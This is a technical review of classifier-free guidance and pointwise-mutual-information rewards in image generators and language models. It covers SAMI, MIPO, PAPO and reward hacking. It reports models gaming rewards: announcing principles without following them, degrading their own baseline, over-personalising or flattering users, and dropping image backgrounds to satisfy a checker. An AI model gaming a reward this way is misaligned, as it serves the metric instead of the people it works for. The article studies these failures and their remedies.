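On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found that the interval improved FID from 20.6 to 15.8. But raters leaned towards the paper's constant γ over the interval, by about 58% to 42%, again with overlapping margins. The FID ranking therefore differed from the raters' preference, as it had for the best constant.

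A gentler version raises γ gradually and lowers it again. The three-stage study by Jin and colleagues compared the options with 10 steps:

| Schedule | ImageReward, γ = 3 | ImageReward, γ = 9 | Saturation, γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Interval | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gradual rise and fall | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

Both schedules prevent severe distortion at γ = 9. At γ = 3, where constant guidance causes little distortion, the interval schedule loses some of the benefit of guidance.

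### Limiting the size of the push

Other remedies keep guidance on but limit how far it can move the prediction, most directly by rescaling. CFG-Rescale shrinks the guided prediction until its values have the same standard deviation as those of the labelled prediction. Adaptive projected guidance (APG) reduces the part of the push that would only enlarge the prediction, and also rescales the push.

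*Angle Domain Guidance* rotates the prediction by at most 60 degrees instead of extending it. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 10 steps, its ImageReward at γ = 10 was 0.97, compared with −0.14 for ordinary guidance. Without the limit on the angle, its score fell to −0.78 at γ = 8. Fixing the length of the rotated prediction as well made almost no difference, which suggests that the match with the prompt depends mainly on the prediction's direction.

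Peng and Ma cap the predicted clean picture directly. Let m_c be the prediction with the label and m_u the one without. Ordinary guidance aims for m_c + (γ − 1)(m_c − m_u). Their method replaces γ − 1 with the largest number β, between 0 and γ − 1, for which

‖m_c + β(m_c − m_u)‖ ≤ Γ · ‖m_c‖

The bars denote the length of the prediction, and Γ is a limit such as 1.05 or 1.1. The program already has both predictions, so applying the cap doesn't require running the network again.

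Suppose m_c has length 1, m_u is zero and γ = 3. Ordinary guidance gives a point at distance 3, which a cap reduces to 1.1. Later in sampling the two predictions move closer together. Once they differ by only 0.04, ordinary guidance gives a point at distance 1.08, so the cap no longer applies. The cap also restricts sideways pushes less. Starting from m_c, a push straight outwards can have a length of up to 0.1, and one at right angles up to 0.46.

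In the test with eight clusters, the cap brought the middle cluster's share down from 69% to 41%, close to the 34% without guidance. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 10 steps and 5,000 prompts, the results were:

| Method | ImageReward, γ = 3 | FID, γ = 3 | ImageReward, γ = 9 | FID, γ = 9 | Saturation, γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guidance | 0.65 | 26.9 | −0.03 | 40.8 | 0.56 |
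| APG | 0.26 | 25.7 | 0.81 | 25.9 | 0.23 |
| Capped prediction | 0.59 | 25.4 | 0.83 | 25.6 | 0.23 |

The comparison at γ = 9 overstates the benefit of the remedies, because ordinary guidance fails at that setting and users can choose a lower one. At its best setting, γ = 5, ordinary guidance had an ImageReward of 0.71, about 0.12 lower than with the cap. On ImageNet with 50 steps, the cap improved FID from 6.52 to 4.11 at γ = 2.5, but only from 2.39 to 2.10 when each method used its best γ.

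The cap limits each prediction separately and doesn't guarantee that the finished images have the right distribution. It also measures length from the zero point of the latent, so the same Γ can be strict in one model and loose in another.

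## What happens when extra dependence on the prompt is trained into a model?

Guidance during sampling runs the network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without. Several methods instead train a single network to give the guided result directly, which roughly halves the computation. In image generators, these methods preserve the benefits of guidance but also reduce variety, as guidance does.

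Related training makes language models follow written principles and user profiles more closely. But the tests mostly measure how well a reply addresses the profile, so they would rarely detect a reply that uses the profile too much.

### Copying a guided image generator

Guidance distillation, introduced in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models* (2022), trains one network (the student) to copy what another (the teacher) predicts with guidance. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes two stages:

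1. The student receives a noisy picture, a label and a randomly chosen γ. It learns to match the teacher's guided prediction at that γ.
2. A second student learns to do the same work in fewer steps.

Because γ is an input, users can still choose it when they generate a picture. But the student is trained to match the guided prediction, including its overshoot, so a perfect student would make the same oversaturated pictures as its teacher at high γ.

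Distribution matching distillation (DMD) trains generators that need only a few steps. *Decoupled DMD* (2025) splits DMD's training signal into two parts. One pulls the student's pictures towards the teacher's distribution for the label. The other is (γ − 1) times the difference between the teacher's predictions with and without the label, which points towards higher PMI. The paper argues that the student learns mostly from the second part, while the matching part mainly keeps training stable. If that is right, these generators are trained largely by a PMI reward.

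### Matched and mismatched labels

Condition contrastive alignment, from Chen and colleagues, doesn't need a guided teacher. It fine-tunes generators that build an image one token at a time, as a language model builds a sentence. The program shuffles the labels within each batch, so every image x comes with its own label c and another label c⁻ that is probably wrong. The loss for each image is

−log σ( β · log[π(x|c) / p(x|c)] ) − λ · log σ( −β · log[π(x|c⁻) / p(x|c⁻)] )

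Here π is the model in training, p is a frozen copy from before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The first term shrinks as the image becomes more likely under its own label than it was in the frozen copy. The second shrinks as the image becomes less likely under the wrong label. β controls the strength of the effect, and λ sets the weight on wrong labels.

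PMI appears because the best way to tell real pairs from shuffled pairs is by the ratio of their probabilities, p(x, c) / (p(x) · p(c)), and PMI is the logarithm of that ratio. With λ = 1 and a perfectly flexible model, training ends when β · log(π/p) equals the PMI, which gives the common score with γ = 1 + 1/β.

In practice, this formula predicts the strength of the effect poorly. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.02, which would correspond to γ = 51, yet their images resemble those from ordinary guidance at γ = 4. They trained for only one pass through the data, which probably left the model well short of the optimum. They also adjusted the strength through λ, because changing β had less predictable effects.

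The next table shows what the training did to two generators. Precision measures how many generated images look like real ones, while recall, as before, measures variety:

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGen-L, before | 19.00 | 64.7 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| LlamaGen-L, after | 3.43 | 288.2 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| VAR-d24, before | 6.20 | 154.3 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
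| VAR-d24, after | 2.63 | 298.8 | 0.84 | 0.55 |

The images look much better but cover less of the real variety, as they do with guidance during sampling. The loss scores whole images, so its optimum is the tilted distribution that ordinary guidance is meant to sample from but doesn't reach. The lost variety therefore seems to come at least partly from that distribution, and not only from the way samplers approximate it.

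### When only the gap counts

Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train language models on pairs of better and worse responses. They treated the matched pair as the better response. DPO measures how much training has raised the log probability of each response, and rewards only the difference.

DPO failed badly on LlamaGen-L. FID rose from 19.0 to 61.7, and precision and recall fell to 0.36 and 0.40. According to the training logs, the images became less and less likely under their correct labels. DPO allows this because it rewards a wider gap between the log probabilities under the right and wrong labels, even if both fall. If the log probability falls by 5 under the right label and by 12 under the wrong one, the gap grows by 7, just as it would if only the log probability under the wrong label had fallen, by 7. On VAR-d24, precision rose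 to 0.85 but recall dropped to 0.34.

The loss in condition contrastive alignment has a separate term for each label, so lowering an image's likelihood under the right label raises that label's term, regardless of the image's likelihood under the wrong label.

Language models can show the same weakness. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun et al., 2025) reports that DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and proposes a different loss to prevent it. This matters for the personalisation method below, which also uses DPO on matched and mismatched pairs.

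### Training without a contrast

Guidance-free training, from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, avoids the contrast by rearranging the guidance formula. If

guided = γ · conditional − (γ − 1) · baseline

then

conditional = (1/γ) · guided + (1 − 1/γ) · baseline

The network outputs the guided prediction. Training mixes this with the network's own blank-label prediction in these proportions and fits the mixture to the noise in real labelled pictures, as with any conditional model. The network also takes 1/γ as an input. Training draws this value at random between 0 and 1 so that the finished model works at any guidance scale.

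Training does not reward making the baseline worse here, because the baseline learns from examples with blank labels and the program blocks the mixture from adjusting it. Errors in the baseline still carry over to the guided prediction, multiplied by γ − 1, as in ordinary guidance.

These are the FID scores for four generators. The first three make ImageNet pictures from labels, and Stable Diffusion works from text:

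| Model | No guidance | Guidance during sampling | Distillation | Matched and mismatched labels | Guidance-free training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | 9.34 | 2.11 | 2.11 | | 1.99 |
| LlamaGen-3B | 9.44 | 2.22 | | 2.69 | 2.21 |
| VAR-d30 | 5.26 | 1.92 | | 2.54 | 1.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 22.55 | 7.87 | 8.16 | | 8.10 |

Guidance-free training matches ordinary guidance almost exactly, and the DiT-XL/2 result took 2% of the original training time. Changing γ trades FID against the Inception Score or, for text prompts, against CLIP's match score, along nearly the same curve as ordinary guidance.

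A related method in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reached an FID of 1.34 on ImageNet. None of these results is evidence that training guidance into the network removes its side effects, and there is little reason to expect it to, since the methods are designed to produce the same guided result.

### Following written principles

SAMI, the method from Fränken and colleagues, applies a similar contrast to language models. A "constitution" here is a short list of principles for the model to follow. Training works like this:

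1. A language model writes principles and their opposites, such as a principle asking for detailed answers and one asking for vague answers. The program combines these into different constitutions.
2. For each question, the program picks two constitutions, and the model in training writes one response to each.
3. The program calculates the probability of each response under each constitution, which gives a two-by-two grid.
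4. Training raises the probability of each response under its own constitution, compared with the two mismatched combinations in the grid.

More precisely, step 4 averages two rewards. One compares the same response under the two constitutions, and the other compares the two responses under the same constitution. Because there are only two constitutions and two responses, neither reward can exceed 1 bit.

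The method needs no human ratings. Fränken and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, which had no instruction training, and asked GPT-4 which of two responses better followed the principles. The trained model beat the original in 66% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 77% on harmful ones. It beat Mistral's own instruction-trained version in 54% and 57%, respectively.

Results on summaries of Reddit posts were mixed. The trained Mistral-7B won less than half of its comparisons against the instruction-trained Mistral, while a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, won at least 65%. Llama-3-70B, trained on varied principles such as "talk like a pirate", won up to 67% of comparisons against its original version on principles it had not been trained on.

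Fränken and colleagues warn that training for too long, or without enough restraint, can make the model forget what it knew and write "gibberish". They kept training very short by restarting every round from the original model, so the final Mistral-7B received only six updates, based on 768 questions. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour, didn't help in their first tests.

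So a ceiling on the reward doesn't prevent collapse, possibly because both halves of the reward are ratios. They measure how well a response matches its constitution compared with the alternatives, but not how likely the response is.

SAMI also made conversational replies longer, and GPT-4 tends to favour long replies. The conversational win rates above correct for this by averaging two separate win rates, one for replies longer than the original model's and one for shorter replies.

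Some of the trained model's replies explicitly mention the principles they are following. One constitution says that responses should be "detailed and insightful". When asked how to make a pumpkin pie, the trained Mistral-7B described its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe had six steps, the same number as the original model's, and one fewer ingredient. Its reply to a request for pranks with a pen began "As per the constitution" and included the same doodle twice.

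A model can easily earn this reward by announcing a principle. The words "detailed and insightful" are much more likely under a constitution that contains them than under one that asks for vagueness, whether or not the recipe is detailed. Fränken and colleagues call these samples representative, but they didn't count how often the model announces a principle.

### Preferring the reply that fits the user

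MIPO, from Nam and colleagues, applies the same idea to personalisation. Suppose someone whose user profile lists a PhD in mathematics asks a chatbot to explain random variables.

1. The reference model answers with the question and the profile in its prompt. This becomes the preferred reply.
2. The same model answers again with the profile missing, or with another person's profile, such as that of a seventh-grader. This becomes the rejected reply.
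3. DPO trains a copy of the model to favour the first reply over the second.

Nobody checks whether the preferred reply is better. Across many such pairs, what separates the two groups is how much more likely the profile makes each reply. If c is the profile and x the question, the implied reward is

log p(y|x, c) − log p(y|x)

with both probabilities from the fixed reference model. This is the PMI between reply and profile, given the question. In theory, the penalty weight of 0.1 that Nam and colleagues list among their settings corresponds to γ = 11, but they used a very low learning rate and mostly a single pass through the data. As with the image generators, the trained models are probably nowhere near that optimum.

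The experiments covered five small models and three datasets. One dataset, Community Alignment, records which replies people in five countries preferred. GPT-4o inferred each person's profile from those choices. A larger language model then scored replies from 1 to 5 for how well they addressed the profile, and a reply counted as a win if it scored at least as high as the one the person had chosen.

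The table shows win rates on this dataset, in per cent. "Online PMI" means reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm, in which the model in training supplies both probabilities in the reward:

| Model | Profile in prompt, no training | Online PMI | Online PMI plus a judge's score | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.0 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
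| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.5 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.0 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 81.5 |

(The two 3B models have identical figures for both online methods, margins of error included, so one set may be a copying mistake.)

MIPO beat prompting alone for all five models on all three datasets, although the gain for the 7B model on one dataset was only half a point. These figures somewhat overstate MIPO's advantage, because each is the best result from several ways of choosing the rejected replies. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, those ways gave 68.0%, 71.8% and 78.8%.

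### Does the fixed reference model make the difference?

Nam and colleagues attribute the weaker results of online PMI to reward hacking, which is plausible given how much a model can gain by worsening its own baseline. But they didn't track the baseline's probabilities during training, so this explanation for the low win rates is an inference.

The full results are more mixed than those for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Across the five models and three datasets, online PMI did better than prompting in eight comparisons and worse in seven. The large drop on Community Alignment occurred in one model.

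A weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model could also explain some of the damage. Nam and colleagues list a penalty of only 0.001 in their PPO settings, compared with 0.1 in MIPO, but the two rewards are on different scales, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

SAMI also relies on the probabilities of the model being trained, but compares them across several profiles. It did nearly as well as MIPO, scoring higher in three of the fifteen comparisons, lower in eight and the same in four. This kind of reward can therefore work without a frozen reference model. Calculating the baseline from other people's profiles also seems to protect it.

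With the 7B model, the best method was the online reward that added a judge's score to PMI. Its win rate on Community Alignment was 86.0%, against 81.5% for MIPO, and it also led by about five points on the other two datasets. Most of the lead on those two came from the judge, because training on the judge's score alone gave 63.4% and 76.2%, and adding PMI raised these to only 64.4% and 78.6%. On Community Alignment, adding PMI raised the win rate by 5.5 points.

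These 7B results come from single training runs, and the 4.5-point gap on Community Alignment is only nine replies out of 200. They still show that an online PMI reward doesn't always fail. A larger model may be harder to push into degenerate behaviour, or the judge's score may have prevented such behaviour.

### Larger models and mathematics

MIPO also helped Llama-3.3-70B, but less. Four language models from OpenAI and Google judged its replies against those of the same model without MIPO training, which had the same profile in its prompt. They chose the MIPO-trained model's replies 54% to 62% of the time, depending on the judge and the type of rejected reply.

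In mathematics and science questions there is no profile, so the signal is the question itself. The preferred reply answers the right question and the rejected one answers a different question. These are average accuracies over two sets of maths problems and two of science questions:

| Model | Before | After MIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.6% | 75.2% |
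| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7% | 92.2% |

A model can improve at arithmetic without being shown any correct answers. Training Llama-3.2-1B to imitate the same preferred replies, with no rejected ones, lowered its average to 35.5%, so the gain doesn't come from training on its own answers alone. Small models may drift from the question, and the contrast with rejected replies penalises answers that could belong to some other problem. Larger models drift less, which would explain why they gain less.

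The rejected replies also need to be realistic. In a personalisation test, Nam and colleagues replaced them with random letters and digits. Qwen2.5-1.5B then won 34.5% of comparisons, compared with 56.0% when the rejected replies were written for another person's profile. Any sensible reply is better than random characters, so those pairs contain no information about the profile.

### More variety between users, perhaps less for each

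This kind of training made images less varied, but MIPO made Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies more varied. Nam and colleagues measured the average overlap in wording among each model's replies. It fell from 0.310 to 0.256 for the 1.5B model but hardly changed for the 7B model (0.310 to 0.309).

Both effects are consistent with the reward, because mutual information can be written as

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

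where H(Y) is the entropy of all the outputs, a measure of their total variety, and H(Y|C) is the average entropy for a single signal. A model can raise the total by making replies to different people more different, by making replies to the same person more alike, or both. The overlap measure mainly reflects the first. Nobody measured the second for personalised replies, but on multiple-choice questions the trained models did spread their probability over fewer options when they answered correctly.

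### Can the tests detect too much personalisation?

In the main tests, the judge gave a score of 1 to a general reply and 5 to one that "sufficiently addresses the user's preference". A reply that works the profile into every sentence can also score 5. The tests of the 70B model used more detailed criteria, but these can also fail to penalize excess. One criterion, for rich, descriptive language, gives the highest mark to the most vivid reply, with no deduction for overwriting.

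This puts the evaluation very close to the training reward, since both favour replies that fit the profile. For example, after MIPO training, 93.7% of the time the very small Llama-3.2-1B equalled or beat the replies that people had preferred. That figure is believable as a measure of how often the model mentions what the profile asks for, but not as a measure of overall quality.

Nam and colleagues checked the judges against people's real choices and report agreement of about 92% or more, but that figure counts ties as agreement. When the judge had to score the preferred reply strictly higher, agreement was between 63% and 78%. Counting ties can be very misleading. Qwen2.5-3B, another model they tested as a judge, gave most replies on Community Alignment a 5, so it agreed with people 100% of the time when ties counted as agreement and 6% of the time when they didn't.

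One of their sample replies suggests what excess might look like. The user likes answers that are thoughtful about "dietary restrictions, cultural tastes, or health-related matters", and asks why a speaker in a dialogue, who says they were longing for a salad, decided to join a colleague for lunch. The trained model's first three headings were "Dietary Preferences", "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters". Under the second, it suggested that the speaker might have a cultural preference for salads. The reply was still better than the untrained model's, which misunderstood the question and gave the coffee shop as the cause. One example can't show how often the trained model repeats a user's stated preferences like this.

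The reward gives a reason to expect irrelevant references to a user's profile, because a reply that rightly ignores the profile can't earn anything for doing so. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the profile mentions sailing and the user asks for 15% of 80. The plain reply "12" has a probability of 0.95 with or without the profile, so its PMI is zero. The reply "12, a good speed in knots for your yacht" might have a probability of one in a thousand with the profile and one in a million without it, which gives a PMI of nearly 10 bits. In the common score, the two replies are about even at γ = 2, and the yacht reply scores much higher at larger values of γ.

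Researchers who study simulated people have tried to measure this kind of excess. In *CoMPosT* (2023), Cheng, Piccardi and Yang asked language models to speak as members of particular groups. They counted a simulation as caricature if it was distinguishable from the model's default voice and also exaggerated the characteristics associated with the group. GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to caricature. A PMI reward directly encourages replies that are distinguishable from the default, but the MIPO evaluation doesn't test for exaggeration, so it can't separate a well-fitted reply from a caricature.

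*OP-Bench* (2026) tests assistants that remember earlier conversations for three kinds of over-personalisation: irrelevant use of memories, repetition, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Assistants with a memory system scored 26.2% to 61.1% lower than the same models in the base setting. Systems that built summaries or user profiles tended to do worse than those that simply looked up relevant notes.

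Even the simpler kind of memory made GPT-4o-mini over-personalise more. Its score fell from 99.9 to 77.6 on fully irrelevant cases and from 81.0 to 38.6 on sycophancy about facts, where higher scores mean less over-personalisation.

These results show that models can overuse personal information even when nothing rewards them for it. They don't show that PMI training causes over-personalisation, because these assistants had no such training. MIPO rewards a model for relying more on personal information, which would plausibly make the problem worse, but Nam and colleagues didn't test this. A direct test would be to run *OP-Bench* on the same model before and after MIPO training, including questions for which the best reply ignores the profile.

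## How do models exploit a reward for using their input?

MIPO uses a frozen copy of the model for both predictions in its reward. Perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), from Wang and colleagues (not the AdaCAD team), uses the model being trained for both. PAPO improved visual reasoning when the reward had a low weight, but the model collapsed when the weight was slightly higher. Wang and colleagues describe this collapse as hacking, but their measurements fit unstable training at least as well. Exploitation is easier to see in image generators, where a reward for matching the prompt can rise while the pictures lose their backgrounds.

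### The PAPO objective

Wang and colleagues began by examining 200 wrong answers from a 3-billion-parameter (3B) model they had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with pictures. In 67%, the model had misread the picture, for example by assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle.

The ordinary method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question, here five. An answer scores 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise, and training favours answers that beat the group's average. PAPO maximises this accuracy term plus four others:

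accuracy term − β · D(π ‖ π_ref) + κ · D(π ‖ π_mask) − η₁ · H(π) − η₂ · H(π_mask)

- The accuracy term is clipped, which limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability.
- D(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a frozen reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it.
- D(π ‖ π_mask) is the bonus. It is the average of log π(y|image) − log π(y|masked image) over the model's own answers, so it rewards PMI with a masked image as the baseline. Its weight is κ here (the paper uses γ).
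- H(π) and H(π_mask) are the entropies of the two predictions. Wang and colleagues added these terms to some runs to keep both entropies low.

The bonus doesn't depend on correctness, so a wrong answer earns as much as a right one if masking the image changes both answers' probabilities by the same factor.

### How much the bonus helps

Wang and colleagues also tried the bonus with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the reference penalty and skips questions where the answers are all right or all wrong. These are average accuracies over nine sets of test questions:

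| Model | Method | Without bonus | With bonus | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 17.5% |

The 17.5% gain is misleading because the 7B model trained with DAPO alone broke down late in training. With an entropy penalty added to stabilize training, that model reached 62.3%, 0.9 points below PAPO.

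Counting objects also accounts for much of the improvement. With GRPO, the bonus raised the 7B model's counting accuracy from 73.9% to 89.8%, which is 61% of its total gain across the nine sets. Its accuracy on the other eight rose by an average of 1.3 points.

Removing the reference penalty from GRPO helped about as much as adding the bonus. That change alone brought the 3B model to 50.2% and the 7B model to 61.3%. Adding the bonus and the entropy terms as well raised those scores to 53.2% and 61.5%. The bonus therefore seems to help the smaller model, but there is little evidence that it helps the larger one.

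A manual check found 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO than with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also followed up 60 questions where the GRPO model misread the picture. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly, still misread the picture in 24%, and made a different kind of mistake in 25%.

They also tested whether the model had learned to rely on irrelevant images, by attaching pictures of random noise to text-only questions. The 3B model scored 40.7% with the bonus and 39.3% without it, and the 7B model scored 50.6% with it and 50.8% without it. So noise did no noticeable harm. A realistic but unrelated photograph would be a harder test, because noise is easy to ignore.

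### From the best setting to collapse

The next table shows what happened to the 3B model as the weight on the bonus rose. The vision-dependent tests are those where the text of the question gives few clues:

| Weight κ | General tests | Vision-dependent tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.9% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| 0.005 | 52.4% | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| 0.02 | 53.4% | 45.6% | 49.9% |
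| 0.04 | 31.2% | 38.3% | 34.4% |

Someone who tuned the weight by accuracy would see steady improvement up to 0.02 and no warning that the model would collapse at 0.04, even with the entropy terms. In other settings, 0.02 was already too high. The 7B model collapsed at that weight without the entropy terms, and removing the reference penalty led to collapse at the same weight even with the entropy terms.

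The baseline also mattered, and masking 60% to 80% of the image worked best. A fully black image produced a smaller gain (48.5%, against 49.3% with 60% masked) and a faster collapse. Wang and colleagues suggest that using a black image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of what the image shows. A black image may also be easier to exploit, because the model can recognise it and predict badly only then, without changing its answers to unmasked images.

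Collapsed models wrote text unrelated to the question. In one example on the project page, *PAPO*, a right triangle's missing side is √21. The collapsed model mistook that side for the longest one and got √29. It then filled the answer box with page-formatting code and repeated it several times. When GPT-4.1-mini rated how well responses related to the question, the collapsed 7B model scored about 18% lower than a model trained with GRPO alone.

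### Exploitation or instability?

Several measurements changed as a run collapsed:

- The divergence that the bonus rewards fell sharply, along with the reward for correct answers.
- More and more tokens reached the upper clipping limit.
- The entropy of both predictions rose.

The fall in the divergence is hard to reconcile with calling this "hacking". Skalse and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking a proxy as doing well on it but badly on the real aim, whereas the model here ended up doing badly on both.

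Wang and colleagues argue that the model exploits the bonus by writing unpredictable text. Their evidence is that the divergence varied about 8.4 times as much from token to token in the collapsed model as in the GRPO model. But a high variance doesn't imply a high average, and a model that had broken down without exploiting the bonus could also have a very uneven divergence.

Another possible explanation is that large updates damage the model before it learns any strategy that increases the reward. The divergence has no upper limit, and clipping applies only to the accuracy term, so nothing limits the bonus's effect on the updates. The project page also reports that the updates become progressively larger during a collapse.

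Exploitation could still have started the process. The model might have widened the gap between its predictions with the full image and with the masked one for a while, then broken down. To find out, researchers would need to track the log probability of the correct answer separately for each image. If it fell first with the masked image while staying the same with the full one, the model was making its baseline worse. The same measurement would help with the online PMI reward in the MIPO study.

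By default, the *PAPO* program doesn't recompute the masked prediction during an update, according to a note in its official code repository (MikeWangWZHL, 2025). Training therefore can't adjust the model specifically to make that prediction worse, which makes direct spoiling less likely. The masked prediction can still get worse as a side effect, because both predictions come from the same network.

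### A formula that favours extreme tokens

The formula printed for the bonus would make instability more likely. Programs usually estimate a divergence from sampled tokens instead of calculating it exactly. Wang and colleagues print the estimate for a response as

r − log r − 1, where r = π(y|image) / π(y|masked image)

The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* gives the standard version, which has the same form but uses the inverse ratio, with the masked prediction on top. The difference is large, as this comparison for a single token shows (in natural logarithms):

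| Effect of the full image on the token | PMI | Formula as printed | Standard estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times more likely | 2.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times more likely | 6.9 | 992 | 5.9 |
| 10 times less likely | −2.3 | 1.4 | 6.7 |

For tokens sampled from the model, the standard estimate averages out to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The average of the printed formula is

[Σ π(y|image)² / π(y|masked image) − 1] − D(π ‖ π_mask)

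The part in square brackets is the chi-square divergence, which a few extreme tokens can dominate. A model trained on the printed formula would gain far more from making one token 1,000 times more likely than from making a hundred tokens ten times more likely.

This may be only a misprint. The paper also prints the entropies as log π. With that sign, the last two terms of the objective would push entropy up, although Wang and colleagues added them to keep it down. The printed formula is therefore only a possible cause of the collapse.

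These details can differ in other versions of the method, so they are worth checking. Hugging Face's *PAPO Trainer* has a default bonus weight of 0.1, which is 2.5 times the weight that ruined the 3B model, though it also masks only 30% of the image. Its documentation says the second entropy term encourages uncertainty about masked images, which is the opposite of the paper's aim. That uncertainty would weaken the baseline and so widen the gap that the bonus rewards.

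### Comparing four repairs

Wang and colleagues tried four ways to rescue the 7B model at a weight of 0.02. Without the bonus, that model scored 58.8%.

| Repair | Effect on collapse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger reference penalty | Prevented | 60.4% |
| Entropy penalty, full image | Prevented | 61.1% |
| Entropy penalty, masked image | Delayed | |
| Both entropy penalties | Prevented | 61.7% |

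The entropy penalty on the full-image prediction contributes most to preventing collapse. It probably helps because stray tokens become common only when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The stronger reference penalty also prevents collapse, but it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Adding the second entropy penalty gained only half a point. If the reported runs used the repository's default setting, that penalty couldn't directly change how the model predicts from masked images, so the gain may be due to chance.

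The strength of the penalties also matters. With both at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the model collapsed late in training. Its average accuracy was still 59.4%, higher than that of the model without the bonus, and its counting score of 92.5% was the best of these runs. Average accuracy can therefore still look good after a collapse has begun.

### Rewarding correct perception

Later methods use dependence on the image in other ways, or check perception directly. Huang's *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* measures how much each token depends on the image. The method gives more weight to responses that depend heavily on the image and updates only the tokens that depend on it most. Correctness still decides whether a response becomes more or less likely, so a wrong answer can't earn a reward by depending on the image. Huang reports gains for models with 7 and 32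 billion parameters.

*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* estimates each token's link to the image from similarities between the model's internal states, without using a masked image. It combines this estimate with the token's entropy and reports stable training.

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, check whether the model's claims about the image are true. A second model, Perceval, compares each claim with the picture and returns the exact words that are wrong. Training then changes the score A of those words to

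A − α · |A|

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a false claim in a good answer with a score of 1 gets 0.5, and one in a bad answer with a score of −1 gets −1.5. Compared with GRPO alone, the 3B model improved by about 4% on visual search, 3% on mathematics and charts, and 1% on other perception tests.

A model can't raise its score here by making its answer more sensitive to the image, because only false claims affect it. It could avoid penalties by making fewer claims, as some captioners did when a judge penalised their errors, or by learning which errors Perceval misses.

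### Pictures without backgrounds

An image generator's score can rise while its pictures get worse, a pattern that PAPO's measurements don't show. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a program that checks whether a picture contains what the prompt asks for. The score without guidance during sampling rose from 0.20 to 0.98. But the pictures often had simple compositions and missing backgrounds, even when the requested objects were correct.

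This happens because the reward covers only what the prompt specifies. A prompt for two dogs and a bench doesn't mention the trees behind them, so drawing trees adds no reward and might cause the checker to make a mistake. Although GenEval isn't a PMI score, it also gives no credit for details the prompt leaves open.

Other rewards for matching the prompt have similar effects. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes generators that were trained to write requested words legibly, such as a name on a shopfront, and produced pictures with noise, blurred backgrounds and other flaws. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) reports that with two earlier training methods, pictures for prompts such as "a dog washing dishes" became more cartoonish and oversaturated as the reward rose.

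The usual defence is a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Liang et al. found that it mainly delays the damage. Penalised runs took longer to reach a given reward, but their pictures then had similar faults to those from unpenalised runs at the same reward. He et al. say the penalty prevented the worst hacking but slowed training. Both findings can be true, because a penalised run may stop at a lower reward, where there is less damage.

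The penalty weight β works as it does with a PMI reward. If two pictures are equally likely under the original generator and their rewards differ by 1, the generator that best optimises the penalised reward makes the higher-reward picture e^(1/β) times as likely as the other, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far the reward shifts the generator, but it applies equally whether the higher-reward picture is better or only fools the checker.

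He and colleagues therefore penalise only the pictures whose reward looks suspicious. They rank each picture within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models. If the training reward is for legible text, a picture that outscores 95% of the batch on that reward but only 35% on average under the other two models is a likely case of hacking. Penalising about 10% of the pictures was enough to prevent hacking in their experiments.

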